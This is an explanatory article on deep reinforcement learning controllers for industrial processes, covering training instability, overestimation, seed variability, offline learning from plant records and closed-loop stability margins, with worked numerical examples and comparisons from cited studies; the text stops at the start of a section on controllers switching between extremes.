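# Deep reinforcement learning in industrial process control: instability, opacity and what explainability methods offer

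## How does a reinforcement learning controller set process parameters?

Process control is the continual adjustment of temperatures, pressures, flows and feed rates in a plant so that it makes a product of the right quality safely and without wasting energy. It is most common in industries that mix, heat, react and separate materials, such as chemicals, oil refining, steel, food and pharmaceuticals. Some processes are continuous, with material flowing in and out around the clock. Others work in batches, where operators fill a vessel, run the reaction to completion and empty the vessel.

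Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Deep reinforcement learning stores the result in a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. In a plant, the network takes in measurements and sets process parameters such as reactor temperature or feed rate. The method has worked well on many simulated processes. Real plants have been slower to adopt it, partly because training is erratic and a trained network can make a process oscillate or cross a limit, and partly because nobody can tell from the weights why the network set one temperature rather than another.

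### The control a plant already has

A learned controller joins a stack of equipment that already works. Picture a stirred tank in which a steam jacket heats a reacting liquid. Operators normally run it at 80 °C. The reaction would go faster if the tank were hotter, but above 90 °C the pressure becomes dangerous. (The figures for this reactor are invented, for illustration.) At the bottom of the stack are a temperature sensor and a steam valve. Between them sits a PID controller, short for proportional-integral-derivative, which compares the measured temperature with a setpoint, the target value it has to hold. It computes the valve opening $u$ from the error $e$, the setpoint minus the measurement:

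$$u(t) = u_{ss} + K_P\,e(t) + K_I\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_D\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The first term, $u_{ss}$, is the valve opening that keeps the reactor steady at the setpoint. The three gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set how strongly the controller reacts to the present error, to the error accumulated so far and to its rate of change. Suppose the steady opening is 40%, the reactor has been 4 °C below the setpoint for five minutes, and it has just begun to warm by 1 °C a minute. With gains of 2, 0.1 and 1, the corrections are 8, 2 and −1 percentage points, so the valve opens to 49%.

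Most controllers in the chemical industry are PID controllers, usually without the derivative term, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025). Plants often connect two in a cascade. A slow outer controller uses the reactor temperature to choose a setpoint for the jacket temperature, and a fast inner controller adjusts the valve to reach it.

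In a continuous plant, an operator or an optimisation program may supply the top setpoint. In a batch plant, it usually comes from a recipe, such as heating by 1 °C a minute to 80 °C, holding until most of the feed has reacted, then cooling. Experts write these recipes largely from experience, and the steps tend to be simple ramps and holds.

Some plants add model predictive control (MPC), which works out a whole sequence of inputs in advance. At each sampling time it takes the current state $x_0$ of the process and solves

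$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} F(x_N) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\quad g(x_k,u_k)\le 0$$

The function $f$ is a model of the process, $\ell$ is the cost of each step, $F$ accounts for what happens after the last of the $N$ steps, and $g$ defines the limits, which here keep the temperature at or below 90 °C. The controller applies only the first input of the sequence, takes a new measurement and solves the problem again.

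Operators watch over all of this and can take the valve into manual control. Apart from everything else stands the shutdown system, with its own sensors and logic, which would cut off the steam at, say, 95 °C whatever the other layers were commanding. Its independence matters more once a learned component enters the plant. Government guidance from December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, lists the bypassing of safety processes among the risks of AI in such systems, along with process models that drift over time. (CISA is the US cybersecurity agency.)

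### Why plants look further

PID control assumes that the process is roughly linear near its operating point, so that doubling the steam doubles the effect. Reactors are far from linear because reaction rates grow exponentially with temperature. Gains that suit the tank at 70 °C may be far too strong at 88 °C. A PID controller also has no built-in 90 °C limit, so engineers can respect the limit only indirectly, by tuning the gains cautiously, and tuning is slow.

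MPC handles both problems if it has a good model. Often it has no such model, or the model is so detailed that the computer cannot solve the optimisation before the next input is due. Brandner and Lucia think this is why so many batch plants still run on hand-tuned recipes.

Reinforcement learning moves the heavy computation to the training phase. After training, the controller chooses each action with one quick pass through the network. Training only requires running a process model forwards and observing the outcome, so it can use models that an optimiser cannot handle. It still depends on the quality and speed of the model, however. A network trained on an inaccurate model learns to control a process that differs from the real plant, and a slow model may take too long to generate enough training data.

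Even so, interest is considerable. *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries* (Paz Ramos and Busboom, 2025) started from 192 database records and kept 62 studies. Process control accounted for 51.6% of them and scheduling for 20.9%. Most of the applications were validated mainly in simulation. The review is not exhaustive, as it mentions a controller for a mineral thickener that its search terms had missed.

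### Where the network sits

In direct RL, the network sets the physical inputs. On the heated reactor, it would read the sensors and move the steam valve, with no recipe or conventional controller in between. The network can instead choose the setpoint, such as 83 °C for the next ten minutes, and let the PID loop move the valve. It can also adjust the PID gains or the numbers in a batch recipe.

A PID loop between the network and the process changes what a bad network output can do. If steam pressure drops suddenly, the loop responds in a familiar way even if the network reacts poorly. But the loop will also drive the reactor to a bad setpoint if the network outputs one, so it limits the speed of a mistake more than its size.

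Reinforcement learning is not always needed to choose setpoints. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) say the need depends on timescale. If the process settles long before prices or demand change, each setpoint is a separate optimisation problem that simpler methods can solve. Reinforcement learning becomes worthwhile when the process and the economics change at similar speeds, because each choice then affects what is possible later.

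### State, action, reward

In the heated reactor example, a direct RL controller makes one decision a minute. The state $s$ is what the controller observes, which here is the reactor temperature, the jacket temperature and the concentration of unreacted feed. The action $a$ is the valve opening. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps state to action, here the neural network. The theory assumes that the current state and action are enough to determine the probability of each possible next state. When measurements lag behind the process, the current readings are not enough, so designers add earlier readings to the state.

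The reward $r$ is a number that scores each minute of operation. It might be the kilograms of product formed, minus a penalty for steam use, minus 2 points if the temperature exceeds 90 °C. If running at 92 °C produces 3 kg more per minute, the gain outweighs the temperature penalty, and training will tend towards breaking the limit. Methods that treat limits as true constraints exist, but Brandner and Lucia observe that in practice most of them amount to penalties of this sort. The rest of the reward also needs careful design. *Reinforcement Learning for Quality-Oriented Production Process Parameter Optimization Based on Predictive Models* (Paranjape, Plettenberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a football robot that, if rewarded only for goals, may score often while conceding more.

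A controller should care about later minutes as well as the current one. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the total discounted reward to expect from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$, and it obeys

$$V^\pi(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s^+)\big]$$

where $s^+$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over what might happen. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one hour (60 steps) away still counts for about 55% of its face value. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts for about 0.2%, and a policy trained that way would in effect ignore any consequence that takes an hour to appear. In slow processes many consequences do. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value over the starting states.

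### How the network learns

The usual methods for continuous quantities such as valve openings are actor-critic methods, which train two networks together. In one common version, a training step goes like this:

1. The actor, the network that will become the controller, reads the state and proposes a valve opening. The program adds some random variation, so that training also covers alternatives.
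2. The reactor model advances by one minute and returns the new state and the reward.
3. The critic, the second network, estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward to expect after action $a$ in state $s$. The program compares this estimate with $r + \gamma Q(s^+,a^+)$, the reward that actually arrived plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next step, and adjusts the critic's weights to narrow the gap.
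4. The program shifts the actor's weights slightly in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

The cycle repeats many thousands of times. Afterwards engineers can discard the critic, switch off the random variation and run the actor alone.

Three algorithms of this family recur throughout the field, and *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how each works. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) removes the incentive to change the policy by more than a small amount in any one update. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns a policy with built-in randomness and adds a bonus for varied choices. Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), a refinement of the older algorithm DDPG, trains two critics, uses the lower of their estimates and updates the actor less often than the critics.

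### Why training happens in a simulator

Early in training, the actor chooses actions almost at random, so no plant manager will let it control real equipment such as a steam valve. Paranjape and colleagues add that processing and evaluation usually take too long for training on the real process. They instead used a predictive model fitted to past production data. Engineers who know the physics well enough can build the simulator from equations.

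The benchmark suite *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) includes a simulated stirred tank that is similar to the heated reactor but needs cooling. The state consists of the temperature, the concentration and the target concentration. The action is a cooling-water temperature between 295 and 302 kelvin, and an episode covers 25 minutes in 60 steps. Each algorithm trained for 50,000 steps, which would take about two weeks of nonstop experiment on a physical reactor. Another process in the suite, a column that transfers a dissolved substance between a liquid and a gas, takes one step an hour, so the same training would take almost six years.

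Bloor and colleagues compared PPO, SAC and DDPG with an MPC controller that had a perfect model and perfect foresight, so it serves as an upper bound on performance and not a realistic alternative. On the cooled tank, all three learned policies followed the setpoint changes, and DDPG came closest to the MPC controller's performance. PPO settled slightly off target for two of the three setpoints. On the column, SAC did best, PPO stayed well off target throughout, and DDPG adjusted the gas flow aggressively in some runs.

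### Explanation and instability

Suppose the trained network opens the steam valve to 60% and an operator wants to know why. Engineers can apply a separate post hoc explanation method after training, without changing the network. It might show that jacket temperature contributed more to the decision than concentration did. Paz Ramos and Busboom describe a study that used decision trees and Shapley values (scores that divide the credit for an output among the inputs) to make a network's choices more transparent. That network decided when to inject cold diluent into a styrene reactor to prevent a thermal runaway.

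An interpretable policy is one that people can read and check directly, such as "above 85 °C, close the valve to 20%". A PID controller whose gains come from reinforcement learning is also interpretable, and Devarakonda and colleagues review one that its designers tried on a tank system. Because a readable rule is what controls the valve, it cannot misdescribe the controller as a separate explanation of a neural network can, although it may still be a bad rule.

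"Instability" also has two meanings here. Closed-loop instability concerns a finished policy. The plant and controller form a closed loop because each reacts to the other, and the loop is unstable if the temperature keeps swinging persistently or ever more widely, or drifts away from its target. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee stability, and Bloor and colleagues note in their 2025 survey that standard formulations do not inherently address it, or even settling exactly on the setpoint. PPO's misses on the benchmark are a mild case of failing to settle on the setpoint. The integral term of a PID controller keeps adjusting the controller's output as long as an error remains. A policy that observes only the present state has no equivalent unless its designers add the accumulated error to that state.

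Training instability is a problem in the learning itself, which may diverge, collapse partway, or produce very different controllers from run to run. Either problem can occur without the other. A run whose reward climbs smoothly may still produce a controller that swings the valve back and forth. Engineers may also be able to use a good controller from a run that later collapsed, if they saved it before the collapse. The PC-Gym comparison does not show how large the training problem is, because Bloor and colleagues trained every algorithm from the same random seed, the number that fixes all the chance events in a run. They then tested each finished policy repeatedly under measurement noise, so the spread in their results shows how one policy varies from episode to episode. A second seed might have changed the ranking.

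## Why does training succeed on one run and fail on the next?

The seed matters because a reinforcement learning program generates its own training data. On the heated reactor, one seed might lead the actor to try valve openings around 40% in its first few hundred steps, while another leads it to try openings around 90%. The critics in the two runs then learn from different data, and because each actor follows its own critic, the next few hundred steps differ even more. Many runs still end with similar controllers, but others don't, partly because the rule for correcting the critic's errors can also enlarge them.

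### Estimates that rest on other estimates

In the critic's target, $r + \gamma Q(s^+,a^+)$, only the reward $r$ is a measurement. The rest is based on the critic's current estimate for the next step, which may be wrong. Using this estimate in the target is called bootstrapping. It lets the critic learn from every minute of a batch before the batch ends, but it also passes errors in one state's estimate back to the states that lead to it.

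A neural network makes this riskier because it uses the same weights for every state. An update that raises the estimate at 80 °C will probably raise it at 81 °C too. This sharing, known as function approximation, lets the network handle temperatures that were not in its training data, but an update can also move its own target.

Reusing old data adds to the risk. SAC, DDPG and TD3 keep past steps in a replay buffer and reuse them many times, which saves simulator time. Much of the buffer comes from earlier versions of the policy, which visited the states in different proportions from the current one. Learning about one policy from another policy's data is called off-policy learning. In their reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy learning the "deadly triad".

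A standard example of the resulting failure, which van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, take from a 1997 paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, has two states and a single weight $w$. The estimated value is $w$ in the first state and $2w$ in the second. The first state leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and the reward is always 0, so the correct weight is 0. Suppose the program updates only the first state, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1:

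$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0 + 0.9 \times 2w - w) = 1.08\,w$$

If $w$ starts at 1, the target for the first state is 1.8, and the update raises $w$ to 1.08. That also raises the estimate for the second state from 2 to 2.16, so the next target is 1.944. The gap between estimate and target has grown from 0.8 to 0.864. After 50 updates $w$ is about 47, although the true value is 0.

Updates at the second state would pull $w$ back down. The error there is $0.9 \times 2w - 2w = -0.2w$, so each update multiplies $w$ by 0.96. One update at each state is not enough, since $1.08 \times 0.96$ is about 1.04. Two updates at the second state for every one at the first would be just enough. A program that learns only from its current policy gets far more than two, because the process stays in the second state once it arrives. A buffer full of old start-ups, with little steady running, might not provide enough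 of these updates.

Changing the settings does not help much. With a step size of 0.01, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.008, so it still grows, only more slowly. A discount factor below 0.5 stops the growth, but on the heated reactor it would shrink a reward ten minutes away to less than 0.1% of its value.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, traces this kind of divergence to the absence of a fixed objective. In supervised learning, the program reduces its error against fixed labels. With bootstrapping, each update also changes the labels, so the overall error may not fall. The basic method is guaranteed to converge if it trains on data from the current policy and its value estimate is linear in its weights. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) cites a case in which training diverged even on data from the current policy.

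Unlimited growth of this kind seems to be rare in deep networks. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of Q-learning, which has no actor and simply takes the action with the highest estimate, on 57 Atari games. They tried 336 combinations of settings per game, three times each, and counted the runs in which an estimate exceeded 100, the limit on true values in these games. With plain Q-learning, this happened in 61% of runs, although no estimates grew without bound. They often exceeded a million and then fell back to plausible levels. Estimates exceeded 100 more often with larger networks, contrary to the researchers' expectation, and less often when the method collected several real rewards before bootstrapping. Atari games are very different from reactors, but an actor-critic method would train its actor on such inflated estimates for as long as they lasted.

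### Why the estimates run high

Q-learning builds its targets from the highest estimate among the available actions, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and the critic's errors are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is −1 only when both errors are −1, which happens one time in four, and +1 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$ instead of 0. With ten such actions, the expected value of the largest estimate is 0.998.

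Bootstrapping then compounds the bias. If every later step contains the same overestimate of 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9, the bias $b$ satisfies $b = 0.9\,(b + 0.5)$, so $b = 4.5$, nine times the original error.

DDPG's actor moves towards the valve opening to which the critic assigns the highest value, even if that value is an overestimate. The effect is similar to taking an explicit maximum over actions, which DDPG does not do. Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, blame overestimation for a DDPG controller that kept switching its inputs between extremes and never settled.

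### What repeated runs show

The best-known warning about seeds is a 2018 study of simulated robots by Henderson and colleagues. They varied only the seed and obtained learning curves that did not overlap, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Researchers now usually report results from 5 to 20 seeds, according to *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026). Five may be too few, since the economics survey cites a 2021 analysis of Atari results by Agarwal and colleagues in which more than half of the comparisons based on five runs per game would have wrongly found that a useless change improved performance.

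Evidence of this kind is thinner in process control. Gu and colleagues at Liveline Technologies, a manufacturing software company, provide some of the most direct. They used the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator that imitates common difficulties of industrial plants, such as delayed effects and hidden states, without modelling any particular plant. The controller receives 180 numbers and sets three inputs to bring an output to a target of 70. Gu and colleagues trained SAC, DDPG and TD3 from scratch 50 times each, for 35,000 steps per run. SAC's results varied widely. DDPG and TD3 runs split into two groups, either close to solving the task or stuck with a very poor score. One failed TD3 run drove the output to 100 and held it there. Gu and colleagues do not report how many runs fell into each group, so the study does not establish how often to expect failure.

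Other results are much more repeatable. Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, tuned PPO and SAC automatically and then trained each with five seeds per task. These are some of their closed-loop costs (lower is better), with the standard deviation across seeds:

| Task | MPC | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stirred-tank reactor | 1332.1 | 1345.5 ± 5.9 | 1399.9 ± 22.1 |
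| Balancing a pole on a cart, noisy states | 88.0 | 251.3 ± 92.1 | 93.3 ± 2.7 |
| The same, with an unmodelled force on the cart | 104.2 | diverged | 96.3 ± 2.6 |
| Hovering a small drone | 4.07 | 4.59 ± 0.34 | diverged |

On the reactor, the seed changed PPO's cost by less than half a percent, although none of the five policies beat MPC. The balancing and hovering tasks are not process control, but they show how much the seed's effect can vary between tasks, even with the same two algorithms and tuning procedure. Gu and colleagues used a standard learning rate instead of searching for a good one, so poor tuning may explain some of the apparent bad luck with seeds in their study. Their task is also harder to observe than the reactor.

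There is also no obviously safe choice of algorithm. In the single-seed PC-Gym comparison, Bloor and colleagues found that SAC came closest to MPC on a system of four connected water tanks, while PPO did best on a crystalliser. On an industrial compressed-air system, PPO converged but SAC failed to do so reliably, according to *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025).

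A plant needs only one good controller, so engineers could train 50 and keep the best. They can also save copies during each run, because, as *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, performance can fall even while a policy is generally improving. But it is hard to tell which policy is best. Gu and colleagues scored each policy on a single episode of 200 steps. The highest of 50 noisy scores will tend to overstate the policy's performance, just as the highest of several noisy value estimates tends to be too high, so the winner needs a second test under fresh conditions. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) uses the variation between runs to calibrate a check on whether a controller is fit to deploy, combining 18 groups of settings with 28 seeds to produce about 500 policies.

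### Settings and penalties

Hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training, can matter as much as the seed. They include the step size, the network's size and the amount of random exploration. When Brandner and Lucia trained 288 direct RL agents with different hyperparameters and rewards on a simulated polymerisation reactor, only 58 completed all the test batches.

The reward needs tuning as well. Gu and colleagues found that the Industrial Benchmark's original reward, which counts only energy use and wear, encourages a controller to do nothing. A reward based only on the squared distance from the target has the opposite fault, because it does not penalize violent control moves. Adding the terms together unscaled fails because the squared error can reach about 4,900 when the energy term is about 400. Gu and colleagues divided the error by 10 before squaring it, which turns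 4,900 into 49, and multiplied energy and wear by 0.005, which turns 400 into 2. The target error then dominates, and the smaller terms separate policies that reach the target. Gu and colleagues also rescaled the network's inputs and rewards to comparable ranges, which they describe as essential for stable training.

Penalties for breaking limits can work well, but they are especially hard to set because the right weight varies from problem to problem. When Bloor and colleagues trained DDPG on their cooled tank with a penalty for leaving the range 321 to 327 kelvin, the measured probability of a violation fell from 0.0727 to 0.0003, with some loss of setpoint tracking. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) warns that the policy may ignore the limit if the weight is too low, and that training may become numerically unstable if it is too high. It gives the same warning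 about rewards tied to a required end state. *CSPO* (2026) adds that smooth penalties generally match a true limit exactly only as their weight goes to infinity, and that large weights can make the training signal noisier and the policy too cautious.

Rare defects with large penalties can make training results vary between runs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (Nievas, Espinosa-Leal and colleagues, 2025) studies press hardening, in which a die shapes a hot steel sheet and cools it rapidly. The reward deducts one point per second of cycle time, or 10 to 30 points per part, and 10,000 points for a defective part. Suppose a faster cycle spoils one part in 1,000, a rate invented here for illustration. Defects then deduct an average of 10 points per part, as much as ten extra seconds of cycle time. Yet a sample of 200 parts has an 82% chance of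 containing no defects, and a critic trained on such a sample would not learn that the faster cycle carries any risk. In a sample with one defect, the average deduction would be 50 points. Training could therefore favor the faster cycle in one run and the slower cycle in another, only because the runs sampled different parts.

### What the usual remedies repair

A target network is a second copy of the critic that the program uses to calculate targets and refreshes only occasionally, so the targets do not move with every update. In the two-state example, suppose the program refreshes the copy every 50 updates. With the copy frozen at $w = 1$, the target stays at 1.8, and 50 updates bring $w$ to 1.796 instead of 47. The refresh then raises the target to 3.23, and $w$ starts climbing again. Van Hasselt and colleagues confirm that target networks slow the divergence in this example but do not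 prevent it. Target networks helped a great deal on the Atari games, where the two variants that took their values from one were the most stable of the four. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) studies the idea theoretically, but for linear value estimates, so its analysis does not carry over directly to a deep critic.

Overestimation needs a different fix, such as double Q-learning, which chooses an action with one network and takes its value from another, so an upward error in the first no longer inflates the target. When Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this correction without the steadying effect of a target network, the share of runs with impossible values fell from 61% to 33%. TD3's twin critics are a more pessimistic version. In the two-action example, taking the lower of two independent estimates for each action and then the larger of the results gives an expected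 value of −0.125 instead of 0.5. A slight underestimate is usually safer because the actor tends to avoid actions that look poor and so does not compound the error, though it can miss a good action this way.

In practice, twin critics learn from the same data, so they may share mistakes. They also don't help a run that settles early on a bad strategy. On the Industrial Benchmark, TD3's runs split into successes and failures much as DDPG's did, although TD3's best runs were far better. Gu and colleagues think the failed policy could not escape its bad strategy through exploration because TD3 learns a single action for each state.

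PPO's clipped updates address sudden changes in the policy. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let $A$ be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ between the two limits. If $A = 3$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the score rises until the action is 1.2 times as likely as before, and then stays at 3.6. One lucky result therefore gives the program little reason to rewrite the policy. PPO also collects fresh data with its current policy and has no replay buffer, which removes most of the off-policy part of the triad.

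The drawback is that PPO needs more simulator steps. It also still relies on a learned estimate of the advantage $A$, and a series of small policy updates can lead to a poor policy, just as one large update can. PPO diverged on the cart with an unmodelled force, while all five SAC policies outperformed MPC on the same task.

### Learning from plant records

Many plants have years of operating records but no simulator good enough for training. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of these records, without trying new actions on the process. This avoids the danger of random exploration, but it also removes the main way of correcting a mistaken estimate.

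Suppose operators of the heated reactor have always kept the steam valve between 30% and 60% open. The critic then has to estimate the value of opening it fully without any examples. If the estimate is too high, the actor will favour a fully open valve. In a simulator, the actor would try this, the temperature would pass 90 °C, and the penalty would bring the estimate down. A fixed record of past operation includes no such trial, so the error goes uncorrected. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) say that target networks and double Q-learning reduce this overestimation only slightly.

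Conservative Q-learning deliberately lowers the estimates for actions that the records do not support. For each recorded action $a$, it adds a term to the error that the critic has to minimise:

$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a)\Big)$$

The sum covers all the available actions, and its logarithm is close to the highest estimate among them. Suppose the recorded action has an estimate of 5 and an untried one has an estimate of 9. The expression in brackets is then about 4.02, and training lowers the estimate of 9. If the untried action had an estimate of 1, the expression would be only 0.02, and little would change. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, under mild conditions, the method's estimates of a policy's value do not exceed the true value.

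However, caution cannot supply missing information. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a coefficient that measures how poorly a dataset covers the situations and actions of the best policy. When this coefficient is infinite, the data cannot support any improvement without further assumptions.

The press-hardening study tested how much variety the data needs. For each part, the controller chooses how long to keep the die closed and how long to let it cool afterwards (5, 10 or 15 seconds each). A part is defective if it leaves the die above 160 °C. Nievas and colleagues trained an ordinary Q-learning policy with two million simulated steps. They then used it to generate five datasets of 20,000 steps each, replacing between 0% and 80% of its choices with random ones, and trained a conservative Q-learning policy on each dataset. They tested the policies on 2,500 parts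 and compared them with a fixed 30-second cycle, which represents normal industrial practice.

| Policy | Time saved | Defective parts |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy that generated the data | 9.21% | 2 |
| Trained on data with no random choices | 9.60% | 0 |
| Trained on data with 20% random choices | 9.75% | 0 |
| Trained on data with 40% random choices | 10.01% | 0 |
| Trained on data with 60% random choices | 9.27% | 0 |
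| Trained on data with 80% random choices | 3.02% | 0 |

The original policy already achieved most of the saving. Offline training added less than one percentage point at best, though it also eliminated the two defects. Nievas and colleagues report only one trained policy per dataset, so the differences among the first three datasets could easily come from the random seed. The drop at 80% is much larger, and the training curves for the two most random datasets were unstable.

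The requirements are hard to meet in an ordinary factory. Nievas and colleagues ruled out the fixed cycle as a source of data because it never varies, but many plants have used fixed settings for years. The best result required a policy that was already good, with 40% of cycle times chosen at random. Their data also came from a simulator, which they used again to check each policy every 1,000 training iterations. A plant with only its records could not run these checks.

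Durkin, Stolte and colleagues obtained varied data in a way that a plant might accept more readily, by running a simulated polymerisation reactor under PI controllers (PID controllers without the derivative term) with randomly varied gains. Their offline policies still tended to settle away from the setpoint. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) replaces the actor with an optimiser. At each step, the optimiser looks for the action with the highest critic's score after subtracting penalties for straying from the recorded data and for changing the inputs abruptly. In simulations of a reactor start-up and a change of paper grade, this method beat implicit Q-learning, an established offline method that avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions. Its average score was also better than that of the best recorded transition.

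## Why can a trained policy oscillate or fail on the real process?

A high total reward in simulation does not show that the closed loop is stable. If the reward subtracts the squared temperature error, a policy loses very little when the reactor temperature swings half a degree either side of its setpoint. The same policy might cause ten-degree swings on a plant whose thermometer lags a minute behind the simulated one. Whether errors shrink or grow depends jointly on how strongly the policy reacts, how late it reacts and how the process responds.

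### The slope of the policy

Let $x$ be the heated reactor's temperature minus its setpoint, in °C, and let $u$ be the change in valve opening from its steady value, in percentage points. Suppose that near the setpoint the reactor follows

$$x(t+1) = 0.9\,x(t) + 0.5\,u(t)$$

with one step a minute. (These figures are invented too.) Left alone, a deviation shrinks by 10% a minute. Each extra point of valve opening adds half a degree.

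Over a narrow enough range of temperatures, a neural network's output is close to a straight line. If the network closes the valve by 3 points for every degree above the setpoint, then $u = -3x$, which is what a PID controller with a proportional gain of 3 and no other terms would do. The slope of the policy acts as a feedback gain, even though nobody chose it. Substituting it into the equation gives

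$$x(t+1) = (0.9 - 1.5)\,x(t) = -0.6\,x(t)$$

An error of 1 °C becomes −0.6, then 0.36, then −0.22. The temperature crosses the setpoint every minute, but the swings die out. For a general gain $K$, the error is multiplied by $0.9 - 0.5K$ each minute. The loop settles as long as this factor stays between −1 and 1, so the gain must be below 3.8.

Now suppose the controller acts on a measurement that is one minute old, so that $u(t) = -3x(t-1)$ and

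$$x(t+1) = 0.9\,x(t) - 1.5\,x(t-1)$$

Substituting $x(t) = z^t$ gives $z^2 - 0.9z + 1.5 = 0$. The roots are complex, so the temperature oscillates, and their magnitude is $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$, so the swings grow by about 22% a minute. If the reactor was at its setpoint until an error of 1 °C appeared, the following errors are 0.9, −0.69, −1.97, −0.74, 2.29 and 3.17. Each correction is based on the temperature a minute earlier. At all but very small gains, the magnitude of the roots is $\sqrt{0.5K}$, so this delay lowers the stability limit on the gain from 3.8 to 2. On a real reactor, the swings would stop growing once the valve reached fully open or fully closed, but the temperature would keep oscillating as the valve moved between those limits.

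A policy that scores perfectly in training can still be unstable on the real process. Suppose the simulator has no delay and the reward is $-x^2$. The best possible policy then has a gain of 1.8, because $0.9 - 0.5 \times 1.8 = 0$ and every error disappears in one minute. With a one-minute delay, this policy still settles, but its swings shrink by only about 5% a minute. If the real valve also adds 0.6 °C per point instead of 0.5, the size of the roots becomes $\sqrt{1.08} \approx 1.04$ and the oscillation grows. Without the delay, the loop would be stable even with the stronger valve, because each error would be multiplied by −0.18 every minute. Two modest errors in the simulator can therefore destabilise the loop together even if neither would do so alone.

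With several state variables, the single factor becomes a matrix, and small errors die out if its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. Engineers can estimate this number by nudging each variable and recording how the next state changes. *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* (2026) applies the test to policies that turn and move simulated rigid bodies. It evaluates 94 closed loops, 55 of them with an actuator error. The largest spectral radius is 0.873, so in every loop small errors near the target eventually shrink by at least about 12% a step. The test covers only small errors, and a wider guarantee needs a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step.

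### How close to the limit learned controllers run

Engineers measure how far a control loop is from instability by its gain margin, the factor by which its gain could increase before oscillations grew, and its delay margin, the extra delay it could tolerate. In the example with a gain of 1.8, the gain margin is about 2.1 (3.8/1.8) without the delay and only 1.1 with it.

Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, measured both margins on a simulated stirred-tank reactor whose output first moves the wrong way after a change in input. They compared four learning algorithms with a linear quadratic integral controller (LQI), a classical design that engineers compute from an exact model. One of the four, TD-MPC2, plans ahead with a learned model. All five controllers optimised the same objective.

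| Controller | Rise time (s) | Overshoot | Gain margin (dB) | Delay margin (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQI | 3.9 | 0% | 40.00 | 1.70 |
| DDPG | 2.3 | 0% | 2.14 | 1.61 |
| TD3 | 1.7 | 0.1% | 2.51 | 1.58 |
| PPO | 0.9 | 12.6% | 1.90 | 0.90 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.6 | 34.5% | 1.83 | 0.70 |

The study defines gain margin in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 40 means a factor of 100. The learned controllers' margins correspond to factors of only 1.23 to 1.34, so a process that responded about a third more strongly than the model would make any of them oscillate. Their delay margins vary more. DDPG and TD3 tolerate nearly as much delay as LQI, while the two fastest controllers tolerate about half as much or less.

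None of the controllers became unstable on the reactor when Agyei and colleagues added a step disturbance and measurement noise. TD3 recovered from the disturbance in about 3.5 seconds, against 6 for LQI. A large gain margin does not guarantee stability either. On a simulated underwater vehicle, LQI again had the largest margin, but it oscillated without bound when Agyei and colleagues limited the rudder's range and speed and added unmodelled dynamics, disturbances and noise. All four learned controllers reached the target under the same conditions, with overshoots of 20% to 58%. LQI failed because of windup, in which the accumulated error keeps growing while the rudder is already at its limit. Standard remedies for windup exist, so the comparison somewhat favours the learned controllers. It still shows that margins for small errors are of little use in predicting what happens once an actuator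 reaches its limits.

### Switching between extremes

A policy that opens the steam valve fully just below the setpoint and closes it fully just above has an almost unlimited slope at the setpoint, so any delay will keep it switching between open and closed. Gu and colleagues' DDPG controller behaved like this on the Industrial Benchmark, but switching can also appear on much easier tasks.

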